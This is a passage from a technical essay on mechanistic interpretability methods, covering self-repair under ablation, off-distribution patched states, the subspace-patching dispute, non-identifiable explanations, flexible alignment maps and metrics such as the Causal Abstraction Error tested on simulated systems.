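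Dependence also does not always carry over from one link of a causal chain to the next, as the example from Lu and colleagues showed. If a hiker survives by ducking a rolling boulder, the survival depended on the ducking and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller cites two conditions from Halpern that together rule this out. Some value of the first variable must be able to produce each value of the middle one, and every path from the first variable to the last must pass through the middle one. Single neurons will rarely meet these conditions, because many other neurons feed into each one and many paths go around it. So if an output depended on component B, and B depended on component A, we still have to test whether the output depended on A.

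Requiring every component to affect the output can also leave out parts of the mechanism. Earlier researchers had mapped the features that Pythia 70M, a small language model, uses to continue numbered lists. One was a "successor" feature with no apparent inputs, because the map included only features that affected the output. Mueller repeated the search with the successor feature's activation as the target and found features for specific numbers, which feed features for sequences of numbers, which feed features for increasing sequences. The search also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect only the texts used in the search.

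### Self-repair in language models

Researchers first noticed backup components in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to". The model correctly predicts "Mary" using attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) called name movers. When researchers ablated the name movers, other heads began copying the name instead.

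*Copy Suppression* (2023) traced this compensation after ablating three name movers. Two heads that normally lower the score of the predicted name accounted for 39 percent of the compensation, because they suppressed the name less once the name movers were gone. The backup heads contributed little before the ablation but promoted the name after it.

*The Hydra Effect* found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model that was recalling facts. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one partly compensated. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the top answer's score by less than the layer had directly contributed to that score.

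These experiments covered narrow tasks or whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect (DE) is what its output adds to the score, or logit, of the correct next token, apart from any influence through later components. They define

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

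If an attention head adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. On a million tokens of text, many of the later heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair, though usually not enough to cancel the loss. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head. An ablation may therefore greatly understate what a head contributed to a single output.

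Part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head adds. Suppose a head adds x to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons that did the repair varied across tokens. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of tokens.

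Another part comes from normalisation. Before computing the scores, a transformer rescales its final state to a standard size. Ablating a head usually makes that state smaller, so the rescaling magnifies whatever remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, this happened 91 percent of the time with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and every time with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard the figure as only a rough guide. (Their discussion gives about the same percentage as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

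When normalisation causes the repair, no other component takes over the head's function. The repair is a side effect of the ablation, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that other cases of self-repair may be too. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

### What joint tests cost

To detect redundancy, researchers have to remove components in combination. Testing 1,000 components takes 1,000 runs individually, 499,500 in pairs and about 166 million in groups of three. Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ components requires all $2^n$ combinations. For suspected backups, researchers also have to hold other components at their recorded values while removing one, and they have to guess which ones to hold.

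Testing a random sample of component combinations takes less compute than testing them all, but may miss the combination that matters. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs, ablates groups of 4, 6 or 8 heads in layers that have 8. It draws three random groups of each size per layer, although there are 70 possible groups of four.

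Mueller suggests a greedy search, which would typically remove the component with the largest effect and then look for the next. But when the output is fully overdetermined, removing any one component has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing which to remove first.

Mueller also recommends switching components on in runs where they are off. Starting from the state (0,0,1), switching on either $h_1$ or $h_2$ gives Y = 1, so two runs are enough to show that each can produce the output on its own. The method takes one extra run per component instead of one per combination of components. But it shows what a component can do, rather than what it did in the original run, and it may force an activation that the model would never have in that context.

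### States that no input produces

A patch combines parts of two internal states, and the combination may be one the model cannot reach in normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. They prove that such mixing can produce points outside nearly any shape, except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

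Averages can have the same problem. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. The mean of those activations is the centre of the circle, a value the pair never takes.

An unnatural state is harmless if the later computation ignores whatever makes it unnatural. It becomes a problem when it activates a pathway that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network that has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and three units:

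$$u_1=\max(0,\,0.75a+0.25b+0.5d-0.5)$$
$$u_2=\max(0,\,b-0.5),\qquad u_3=\max(0,\,a+b-c-d)$$

The network assigns a state to class A if the three units add up to more than 0. The natural states of class A are (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,1,0), and those of class B are (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,1,1). To turn a B state into an A state, a common kind of patch adds the difference between the class averages, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

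| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1,0,1,0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0,1,1,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0,0,1,0) or (0,0,1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,1,0) after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,0,1,1) after the patch | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch works on both B states, but for (0,0,1,0) it works entirely through $u_3$, which is off for every natural state. Its success therefore does not show that the network normally recognises class A this way.

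For the patched run itself, though, the correct answer is that $u_3$, which is normally silent, produced the output. Realisation weights based on ordinary frequencies would rule this answer out.

Grant and colleagues check their diagnosis by moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The network then no longer assigns it to class A, and they take this as confirmation that the patch worked only because the state was unnatural. I doubt that the check shows this, given the results in the table.

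The nearest mixture is the average in the last row. No input produces that state either, and its total is 0 even though both A states have positive totals. Moving to this average also undoes the patch on (0,0,1,1). That patch had worked through $u_1$, a unit that natural A states use.

An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context variable. The model classifies the patched state (0,0,1,0) as A when the context variable is below 0.75 and as C when it is above, although the variable would normally have to reach at least 1 to produce a C. A researcher who tested the patch only in low-value contexts would miss the switch to C.

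Researchers can more easily establish how often real interventions leave the natural range than how often this matters. Grant and colleagues tested three common techniques on language models and found that the altered states were further from natural ones than natural states were from each other. They also note that Lindsey and colleagues, who ran the Dallas experiment, multiplied some feature values by as much as 15.

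### The dispute over subspace patching

Distributed alignment search learns which direction in a layer's activations to patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a direction can control the output without being what the model normally uses. It can do so by combining two parts:

- a disconnected part, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output
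- a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't differ between the inputs

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works by switching on the dormant unit, but the result makes it look as if the patch found where the network stores its input.

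They then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task with Mary and John. They patched an MLP layer (a block of ordinary neurons) that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They also patched the residual stream, which carries the running total of all layers' outputs. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

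| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

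Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect, but the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP result is an illusion and the residual-stream result is real.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the copying network, the third unit obviously stores the input, and patching its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output to 5. But its direction also has a part that doesn't affect the output, and without that part the patch gives only 1.8, or 20 percent of the full effect. They see the supposed illusions as facts about how networks represent information.

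Wu and colleagues also regard changing only 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that many directions could pass such a test without working for any other fact.

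The objection to the test is sound. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, because describing the hidden units in rotated coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. But the MLP result is also odd in a way that doesn't depend on splitting the direction. Patching the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, while patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference.

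### Comparing a part with the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general test. Patching the whole state involves no learning, so it shows what the network itself passes on at that point. They prove that, when a linear approximation is accurate, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction.

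Suppose two inputs differ only in the first of two coordinates, by 1, and the output rises equally with both coordinates. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between the inputs' difference and the direction of steepest increase changes it by 1.207, because the patch also moves the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. Patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. In the case that Makelov and colleagues described, the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole state then has no effect, but patching along the corresponding halfway direction changes the output by 0.5.

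A training objective that rewards larger effects will favour such directions. At the last state before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained alignment search with its usual objective and with one whose target was the effect of switching the whole input. Across fourteen models, the usual objective gave effects far above that target, while the other gave effects close to it. On a set of film reviews, the usual objective tripled the effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Deeper in the networks, its effect exceeded that of the whole-state patch at most locations, including some where the patch had no significant effect.

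The comparison requires only one more patched run per pair of inputs and no training, but it can miss a misleading direction or flag a real one. In the copying network, the misleading direction and the whole state both give 5, so there is no excess. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider real does exceed the whole state, 140.7 percent to 123.6 percent. An excess is therefore a reason to distrust the size of an effect, but it doesn't prove that the direction is irrelevant. The whole-state patch can also create an unnatural mixture if it covers only some positions in the text. In one of the sentiment tests that Tanyel and Ayvaz ran on Pythia-410m, it produced about 120 percent of the effect of replacing the entire input.

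### Keeping patched states close to natural ones

Some precautions take almost no effort. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the final state most, or freezing the normalisation factor during an ablation. A direct comparison with natural activations takes more work, since the researcher has to collect many natural states with the relevant high-level values and then repeat the patch in different contexts, though they can't test every context.

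Grant and colleagues propose building the comparison into alignment search by adding a penalty for the distance between each patched state and the average of natural states that have the intended high-level values. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. On synthetic data, training with a version of the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 percent in both cases. This training also made the learned directions work better on classes outside the training set.

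This requires labelled natural examples for every combination of high-level values, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a silent pathway may still switch on when the distance is smaller. The target is also an average. In their example with classes A and B, no input produces the average of the two A states, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A.

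## Different explanations that fit the same interventions

Even if researchers keep patched states natural and find every backup component, incompatible accounts of a network may fit all their results. Some causal questions about the network then aren't identifiable from those results.

Joshi and colleagues use several terms to make this precise. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, and the estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data. An equivalence class is a set of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish. The estimand is identifiable if every explanation that remains possible gives it the same value.

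### Why more runs may not help

Suppose an analyst can't look inside the toy network and has only a tool that sets S. The output is never 1 when S is 0, always 1 when S is 2, and 1 in 60 percent of runs when S is 1. The table shows the true account of the network and a rival that fits equally well:

| | True account | Rival account |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for Y | $h_1$ OR ($h_2$ AND $h_3$) | $h_2$ OR ($h_1$ AND $h_3$) |
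| Realisation weights on (1,0) and (0,1) | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Probability of Y = 1 after do(S=1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability that $h_1$ caused an observed Y = 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

More runs of the same tool don't help estimate the probability in the last row. The observed rate of Y = 1 is typically within about 5 percentage points of 60 percent after 100 runs with S = 1, and within about 0.05 percentage points after a million. The extra runs rule out accounts that predict a rate of 65 percent, but both accounts in the table predict exactly 60 percent.

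If the analyst can instead set $h_1$ to 1 and $h_2$ to 0, the first few runs will probably be enough to distinguish the two accounts, because the true one predicts Y = 1 every time and the rival predicts it half the time. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

The same interventions can still identify other quantities, such as how often do(S=1) produces Y = 1. Both explanations imply the same value for that frequency, even though the interventions can't determine which explanation is correct.

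### Counting the explanations of a small network

Unlike this analyst, interpretability researchers can see and edit every activation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this access makes an explanation unique. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively or nearly exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs.

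They searched in two ways, which correspond to two common research strategies. The first starts with a circuit, a part of the network that connects inputs to output. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. In each remaining circuit, they then tried to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The second strategy starts with an algorithm. They took a formula for XOR, looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values, and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent.

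In the circuit search, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm search tested only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. In another network trained on XOR, a search of all 56 formulas up to a certain depth found four that passed.

The number of labellings is so large partly because researchers have to choose the cut-off above which an activation counts as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither of its two inputs is on, 0.5 when one is on, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the cut-off is 0.25 and an AND gate if it is 0.75.

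Some gates also differ only on combinations of signals that never occur. In one example from Méloux and colleagues, a neuron receives two signals, "the inputs are not both 1" and "neither input is 1". The second can't be true while the first is false, so copying the first signal always gives the same result as computing the OR of the two. Méloux and colleagues count copying and OR as separate explanations. An experimenter could distinguish them by forcing the impossible combination, but this would put the network in a state that no input produces.

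The totals therefore exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. They include near-duplicates, and several circuits may be correct at once. When all three components of the toy network are on, $h_1$ alone is enough to produce the output, and so is the pair $h_2$ and $h_3$. A search would find both circuits, and both would be real. The algorithm search is stronger evidence of a problem, because different formulas passed every interchange test.

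As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search excluded circuits that used most of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

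Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the counts don't carry over, but nobody has shown that the ambiguity disappears in larger networks. Preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow the candidates to one, and the researchers doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one.

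### Breaking a tie with stricter tests

A later experiment on another toy network started with two subcircuits that matched the full network's outputs equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. The experimenters edited neurons that the subcircuits shared with the full network and checked whether the outputs changed in the same way. When they set these neurons to ordinary activation values, one subcircuit followed the full network slightly better than the other. Most subcircuits passed this test when the values were extreme, probably because the neurons had reached the limit of their range, so further changes made no difference.

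The experimenters then edited neurons outside the subcircuits. Editing them shouldn't matter if a subcircuit is the whole explanation. Setting them to ordinary values had little effect, but setting them to extreme values made every subcircuit fail.

Counterfactual tests separated the two more clearly. These tests mixed activations from two runs, taking the subcircuit's from one and the rest from the other. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on being sufficient and necessary for the output. Only the subcircuit that had been slightly ahead also got the top score on two further tests, which measured whether the rest of the network could restore the output by itself and whether disturbing the rest could destroy it.

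This result is based on four inputs. Variants of the winning subcircuit with the same neurons but different connections still all received the same scores, so the tests narrowed the equivalence class but did not identify a single explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic and argue that a network contains one idealised explanation of its behaviour for researchers to find. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This would rule out an account that produces the right outputs by the wrong steps. But to compare an algorithm's variables with activations, we need a map from one to the other, and the result depends on which maps we allow.

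### How a flexible map can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of a layer's activations. The definition of causal abstraction is more permissive, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens if the alignment map φ can be any invertible function. A patch then takes the form

$$h^*=\phi^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,\phi(h(b))+P\,\phi(h(s))\big]$$

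This is the alignment search formula with φ in place of the rotation. The patch mixes the base and source in φ's coordinates, and the inverse of φ maps the mixture back to activations.

Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could in principle be put in a numbered list. All finite texts meet this condition.
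2. Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer.
3. In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since the inputs are countable, the hidden states that the inputs and patches produce are also countable. The real numbers are uncountable, so the map can give every natural state its own number in each coordinate. Because different inputs produce different states, each coordinate alone identifies the entire input.

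When a patch mixes coordinates from the base and the source, the mixture still shows where each coordinate came from, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would output after the same intervention. The inverse map can therefore send the mixture to an unused hidden state that makes the network give this output. The third assumption, in its exact form, guarantees that there are enough such states.

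The fourth assumption ensures there is room for the algorithm's variables. The fifth covers runs without a patch, where the map and its inverse cancel out, so the network itself must produce the correct output.

A map built this way is a large lookup table. It carries out the algorithm itself and uses the network only to output the answer, so we can't learn anything from perfect interchange accuracy about how the network normally computes. Keeping patched states close to natural ones, as Grant and colleagues propose, wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If an ordinary input already leads to the required output, hidden states very close to that input's hidden state usually do too, and the map can use one of those.

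Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable in practice. For example, they prove that a transformer with random parameters almost certainly meets the second if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems to be rare.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps, using invertible neural networks, and measured their accuracy on held-out examples. Their first task came from the 2023 alignment-search experiments and involves two pairs of objects. They tested the hypothesis that the network separately computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. When they allowed only rotations, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network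 stores the two equalities. With the flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so that evidence disappeared.

The most flexible map still scored above 80 percent on the same test when the network had random parameters and hadn't learned anything. Guessing would score about 50 percent.

The results on language models were more extreme. The task was again to predict who receives something in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The flexible map reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

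An untrained model doesn't solve the task, so it violates the fifth assumption and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Without patching, its answers are poor and don't depend on the map. The perfect score must therefore come from patched runs, where the map can supply the answer.

Learned maps didn't make every hypothesis fit. The hypothesis that the equality network stores the first object's identity stayed near 50 percent even with the flexible map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small, because the hidden states did seem to contain the first object's identity.

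### Restricting the map or testing it on new inputs

One response is to allow only simple maps. Rotations, for example, aren't flexible enough for the lookup-table construction, and in the largest Pythia model their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task during training. But the restriction is justified only if the network stores the relevant concepts linearly, and there is evidence that some networks store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only simple maps may miss a real mechanism, but if they allow flexible ones they may find a mechanism the network doesn't have, and no principle determines how to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

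Simple maps don't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches using groups of whole neurons, without even a rotation.

A second reply is to require the map to work on new inputs. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe its construction as an extreme form of overfitting. When they used different names in the training and test sentences, the learned map did badly on the test sentences. This safeguard is useful, but only if the new inputs differ enough from the training inputs. The 100 percent scores on untrained models also came from held-out sentences, presumably ones with names that also appeared in training.

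Researchers can also fit the same type of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map does as well there, its success on the trained network isn't evidence of a learned mechanism.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the estimand, the interventions used and the explanations that remain possible before making a claim. The refusal example from earlier shows why. Let x be the prompt, h the activations at some layer and y whether the model refuses. Each kind of evidence leaves rivals standing:

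| Evidence | Estimand | What it supports | A rival that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| h predicts refusal across prompts | $p(y\mid h)$ compared with $p(y)$ | Someone can read refusal off this layer | An earlier layer affects both h and refusal |
| Setting h changes how often the model refuses | $p(y\mid do(h=\tilde h))$ compared with $p(y)$ | This edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | The model normally refuses by another route |
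| Setting h on one prompt, where the model had complied, makes it refuse | $y_{h\leftarrow\tilde h}(x_0)$ | This edit would have produced a refusal in this run | A different mechanism matters on other prompts |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Suppose an edit raises the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses from 20 to 60 percent. With the edit, the model must refuse between half and three quarters of the prompts it originally complied with. Finding out whether a particular prompt is one of them requires more than the averages. If the model isn't sampling its output, rerunning that prompt with the edit is enough.

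Similarly, if patching a component makes the behaviour appear, this supports only the claim that the component can produce the behaviour. To establish that the component is the mechanism, researchers must also show that the output needed it and rule out alternative mechanisms.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often researchers overstate their evidence. They classified each claim by its kind of evidence and its wording, treating verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal. About half could be read as stronger than the method supports. This was a pilot study, and some researchers may use those verbs more loosely.

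### Is a useful explanation enough?

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique and is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic view seriously. Wu and colleagues partly relied on it in the dispute over subspace patching, arguing that a direction that reliably changes the output is useful even if the model normally uses another one. In 2025, Neel Nanda and others proposed that researchers choose practical test tasks connected to their ultimate goals and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks.

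Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is evidence about the ultimate goal only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail in the situations that matter. They point to model edits that stop working when the prompt is rephrased, and to steering vectors (directions added to activations to change behaviour) that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Knowing which explanations remain possible makes such failures easier to anticipate.

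This answer is convincing when conditions change, but it doesn't mean that every use requires a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that different tasks need different amounts of detail. Finding the group of dimensions that carries a concept may be enough to steer a model, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual element.

To support an attribution, the explanations that still fit the interventions need only imply that same attribution. Both accounts of the toy network attribute an observed Y = 1 to the change in S, but they differ on whether $h_1$ was the more likely cause.

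## Tests on systems whose mechanisms are known

When several explanations pass the same tests, it helps to know which wrong explanations those tests can catch. One way to find out is to run the tests on systems that people already understand. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues did this with ten simulated systems, each with a generally accepted high-level explanation.

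One test system is a gas of 128 particles, which roughly obeys the ideal gas law at low density. The others include a population of individual predators and prey, a magnet, part of the gene network of a fly embryo, a microprocessor and a small transformer. The researchers wrote each abstraction map by hand. They also made broken versions for contrast, for example by reversing a comparison in the explanation of the transformer, or by fixing one bit of the processor at 0.

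They then tried more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Some scores compare outputs on ordinary inputs, and others compare the information that internal variables carry or the effects of interventions. They wanted valid explanations to have an error of at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and broken ones to have an error of at least 0.15. Scores based on causal abstraction were best at separating valid explanations from broken ones, and worked on every system. Many of the other scores applied to only a few systems or gave valid explanations a high error.

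### The Causal Abstraction Error

The score they recommend is the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). Like the measure from Beckers and colleagues, it averages e, the gap between the high-level model's prediction and what the network does in a single case. Each case combines a low-level intervention i, a matching high-level one j and background conditions u. The two forms of the CAE take the average in different ways:

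$$\mathrm{CAE}_{\downarrow}=\mathbb{E}_{j}\,\mathbb{E}_{i\mid j}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[e(i,j,u)\big],\qquad \mathrm{CAE}_{\uparrow}=\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[e(i,\tau(i),u)\big]$$

The top-down form, on the left, samples a high-level intervention and then one of the low-level changes that carry it out, so it needs realisation weights. The bottom-up form samples a low-level intervention directly and uses the abstraction map τ to find its high-level counterpart.

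In the toy network, the rule "Y = 1 whenever S is at least 1" had an average error of 0.25 for do(S=1) with equal weights, and no error for do(S=0) or do(S=2). If the top-down form sets S to 0, 1 or 2 equally often, the CAE is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. If the bottom-up form draws the four possible pairs equally often, a quarter of its draws are (0,1), where the rule fails half the time, so the CAE is 0.125.

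Both forms are zero for exactly the same explanations, as long as the sampling can reach every matching pair of interventions. Each form is an average of errors, so a case where the explanation is wrong raises both averages above zero if both forms can reach it. But the forms reach that case at different rates, so a finite sample can lead to different conclusions. Thirty random interventions would miss the toy network's error 7 percent of the time with the top-down form and 2 percent with the bottom-up form.

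The gas test shows that the score can also measure how wrong an explanation is. At low density, the error in predicting pressure was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the Van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the particles and the attraction between them. As the density rose, the ideal gas law became inaccurate first, and at high density both errors were close to 1. Each evaluation used only ten samples.

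Some explanations have two steps, such as a concept-level description of a stand-in for the network. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues prove that the CAE of the whole chain is at most the sum of the errors of its steps. This bound requires that the interventions at the three levels match up and that the distance used is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The bound avoids the factor k by which errors could grow in the theorem from Beckers and colleagues. However, total variation treats any two different deterministic outputs as completely different, so a stand-in whose numbers are always slightly off has the maximum error.

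### Disturbing the unmapped components

In the calculation above, $h_3$ was off in half of the runs. If it were on for every test input, the network would behave like $h_1$ OR $h_2$, and the rule would get a perfect score in both forms even though the explanation wrongly omits $h_3$.

The full version of the CAE therefore sometimes overwrites the unmapped components with random values after the chosen intervention. The high-level model has no variable for these components, so its prediction stays the same, and the error rises if the network's high-level output changes. In the toy network, overwriting $h_3$ with a fair coin flip on every test would bring the errors back to 0.083 and 0.125.

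The ten main systems provide little evidence about this test because most of them have no unmapped variables. The gene network does, and the paper's appendices contradict each other about the logic circuit. Most of the evidence for the test comes from two of six small experiments that the researchers designed separately.

### Six wrong explanations

In each of the six experiments, the broken explanation either gives the right answers on ordinary runs or fails only under particular interventions. The researchers computed every score 100 times for the valid and the broken version and checked whether the results differed significantly. Scores that don't use interventions did not catch the errors consistently. The last column of the table shows which of the main causal scores missed each error. "Plain CAE" means both forms of CAE without the test of unmapped components.

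| What the system does | What the broken explanation gets wrong | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| An unmapped resource changes the final number of prey | It leaves out the resource | Interchange accuracy, plain CAE |
| Y = m OR (a XOR b), with a and b unmapped | It has Y depend only on m | Interchange accuracy, plain CAE |
| m = 2x, z = m + 3 | It has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3 | Interchange accuracy |
| m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | It has y depend on m, as 1.5m + 0.5 | Neither |
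| Y = 1 when M is at least 2, and M is only ever 0 or 2 | It puts the threshold at 1 | Neither |
| m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | It has y depend directly on x, as 3x + 2 | Interchange accuracy |

Only the full CAE, in both forms, caught all six.

The second row resembles the backup components in language models. The route through a and b has no effect while they are equal, so a researcher has to make them unequal to find it, rather than change both in the same way.

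Interchange accuracy does not detect the error in the third row because it compares only final outputs, and each model uses its own value of m. If x is 5 in the source input, the system copies m = 10 and the explanation copies m = 15, but both then give z = 13. Setting m to 10 in both models reveals the error, because the explanation then gives about 9.7 instead of 13.

The last two results for interchange accuracy are the reverse of what the usual definition implies, probably because of how the benchmark implements the measure. Copying m from another run should expose the error in the last row, since it changes y in the system but not in the explanation. It should miss the threshold error, because the two thresholds disagree only at M = 1, which never occurs in ordinary runs.

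### How many interventions are enough

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish the broken explanation from the valid one by their CAE almost every time. The gas required more interventions because its measurements varied more. These figures come from comparing the scores of two explanations, one of them known to be valid. An investigator with a new explanation of a noisy system has no known valid explanation to compare it with, and needs another way to decide how much error to accept.

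In the gene network, a signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the top-down form detected the problem after 25 to 30 interventions, while the bottom-up form took longer. The abstraction map divides the low-level values into ranges, such as "signal on" and "signal off". Top-down sampling picked values well inside each range, but bottom-up sampling often picked values near the edge, where noise easily pushes an output into the wrong range. This raised the error of the valid explanation too, which made the broken explanation harder to identify.

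Disturbing unmapped components slowed detection in the experiment with the wrong threshold. Top-down sampling already sets M to every value in its range, including 1. According to the researchers, the extra disturbances sometimes pushed the system into the same unusual states, which raised the valid explanation's error as well. A mistake at M = 1 is harmless when explaining an ordinary output, because M is never 1 on an ordinary run, but it matters if someone edits M.

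A simple calculation shows how the number of interventions depends on how rare an error is. Suppose an explanation is wrong in a fraction p of the cases that the sampling can produce, and each test is an independent draw. All n tests miss the error with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once, we need

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

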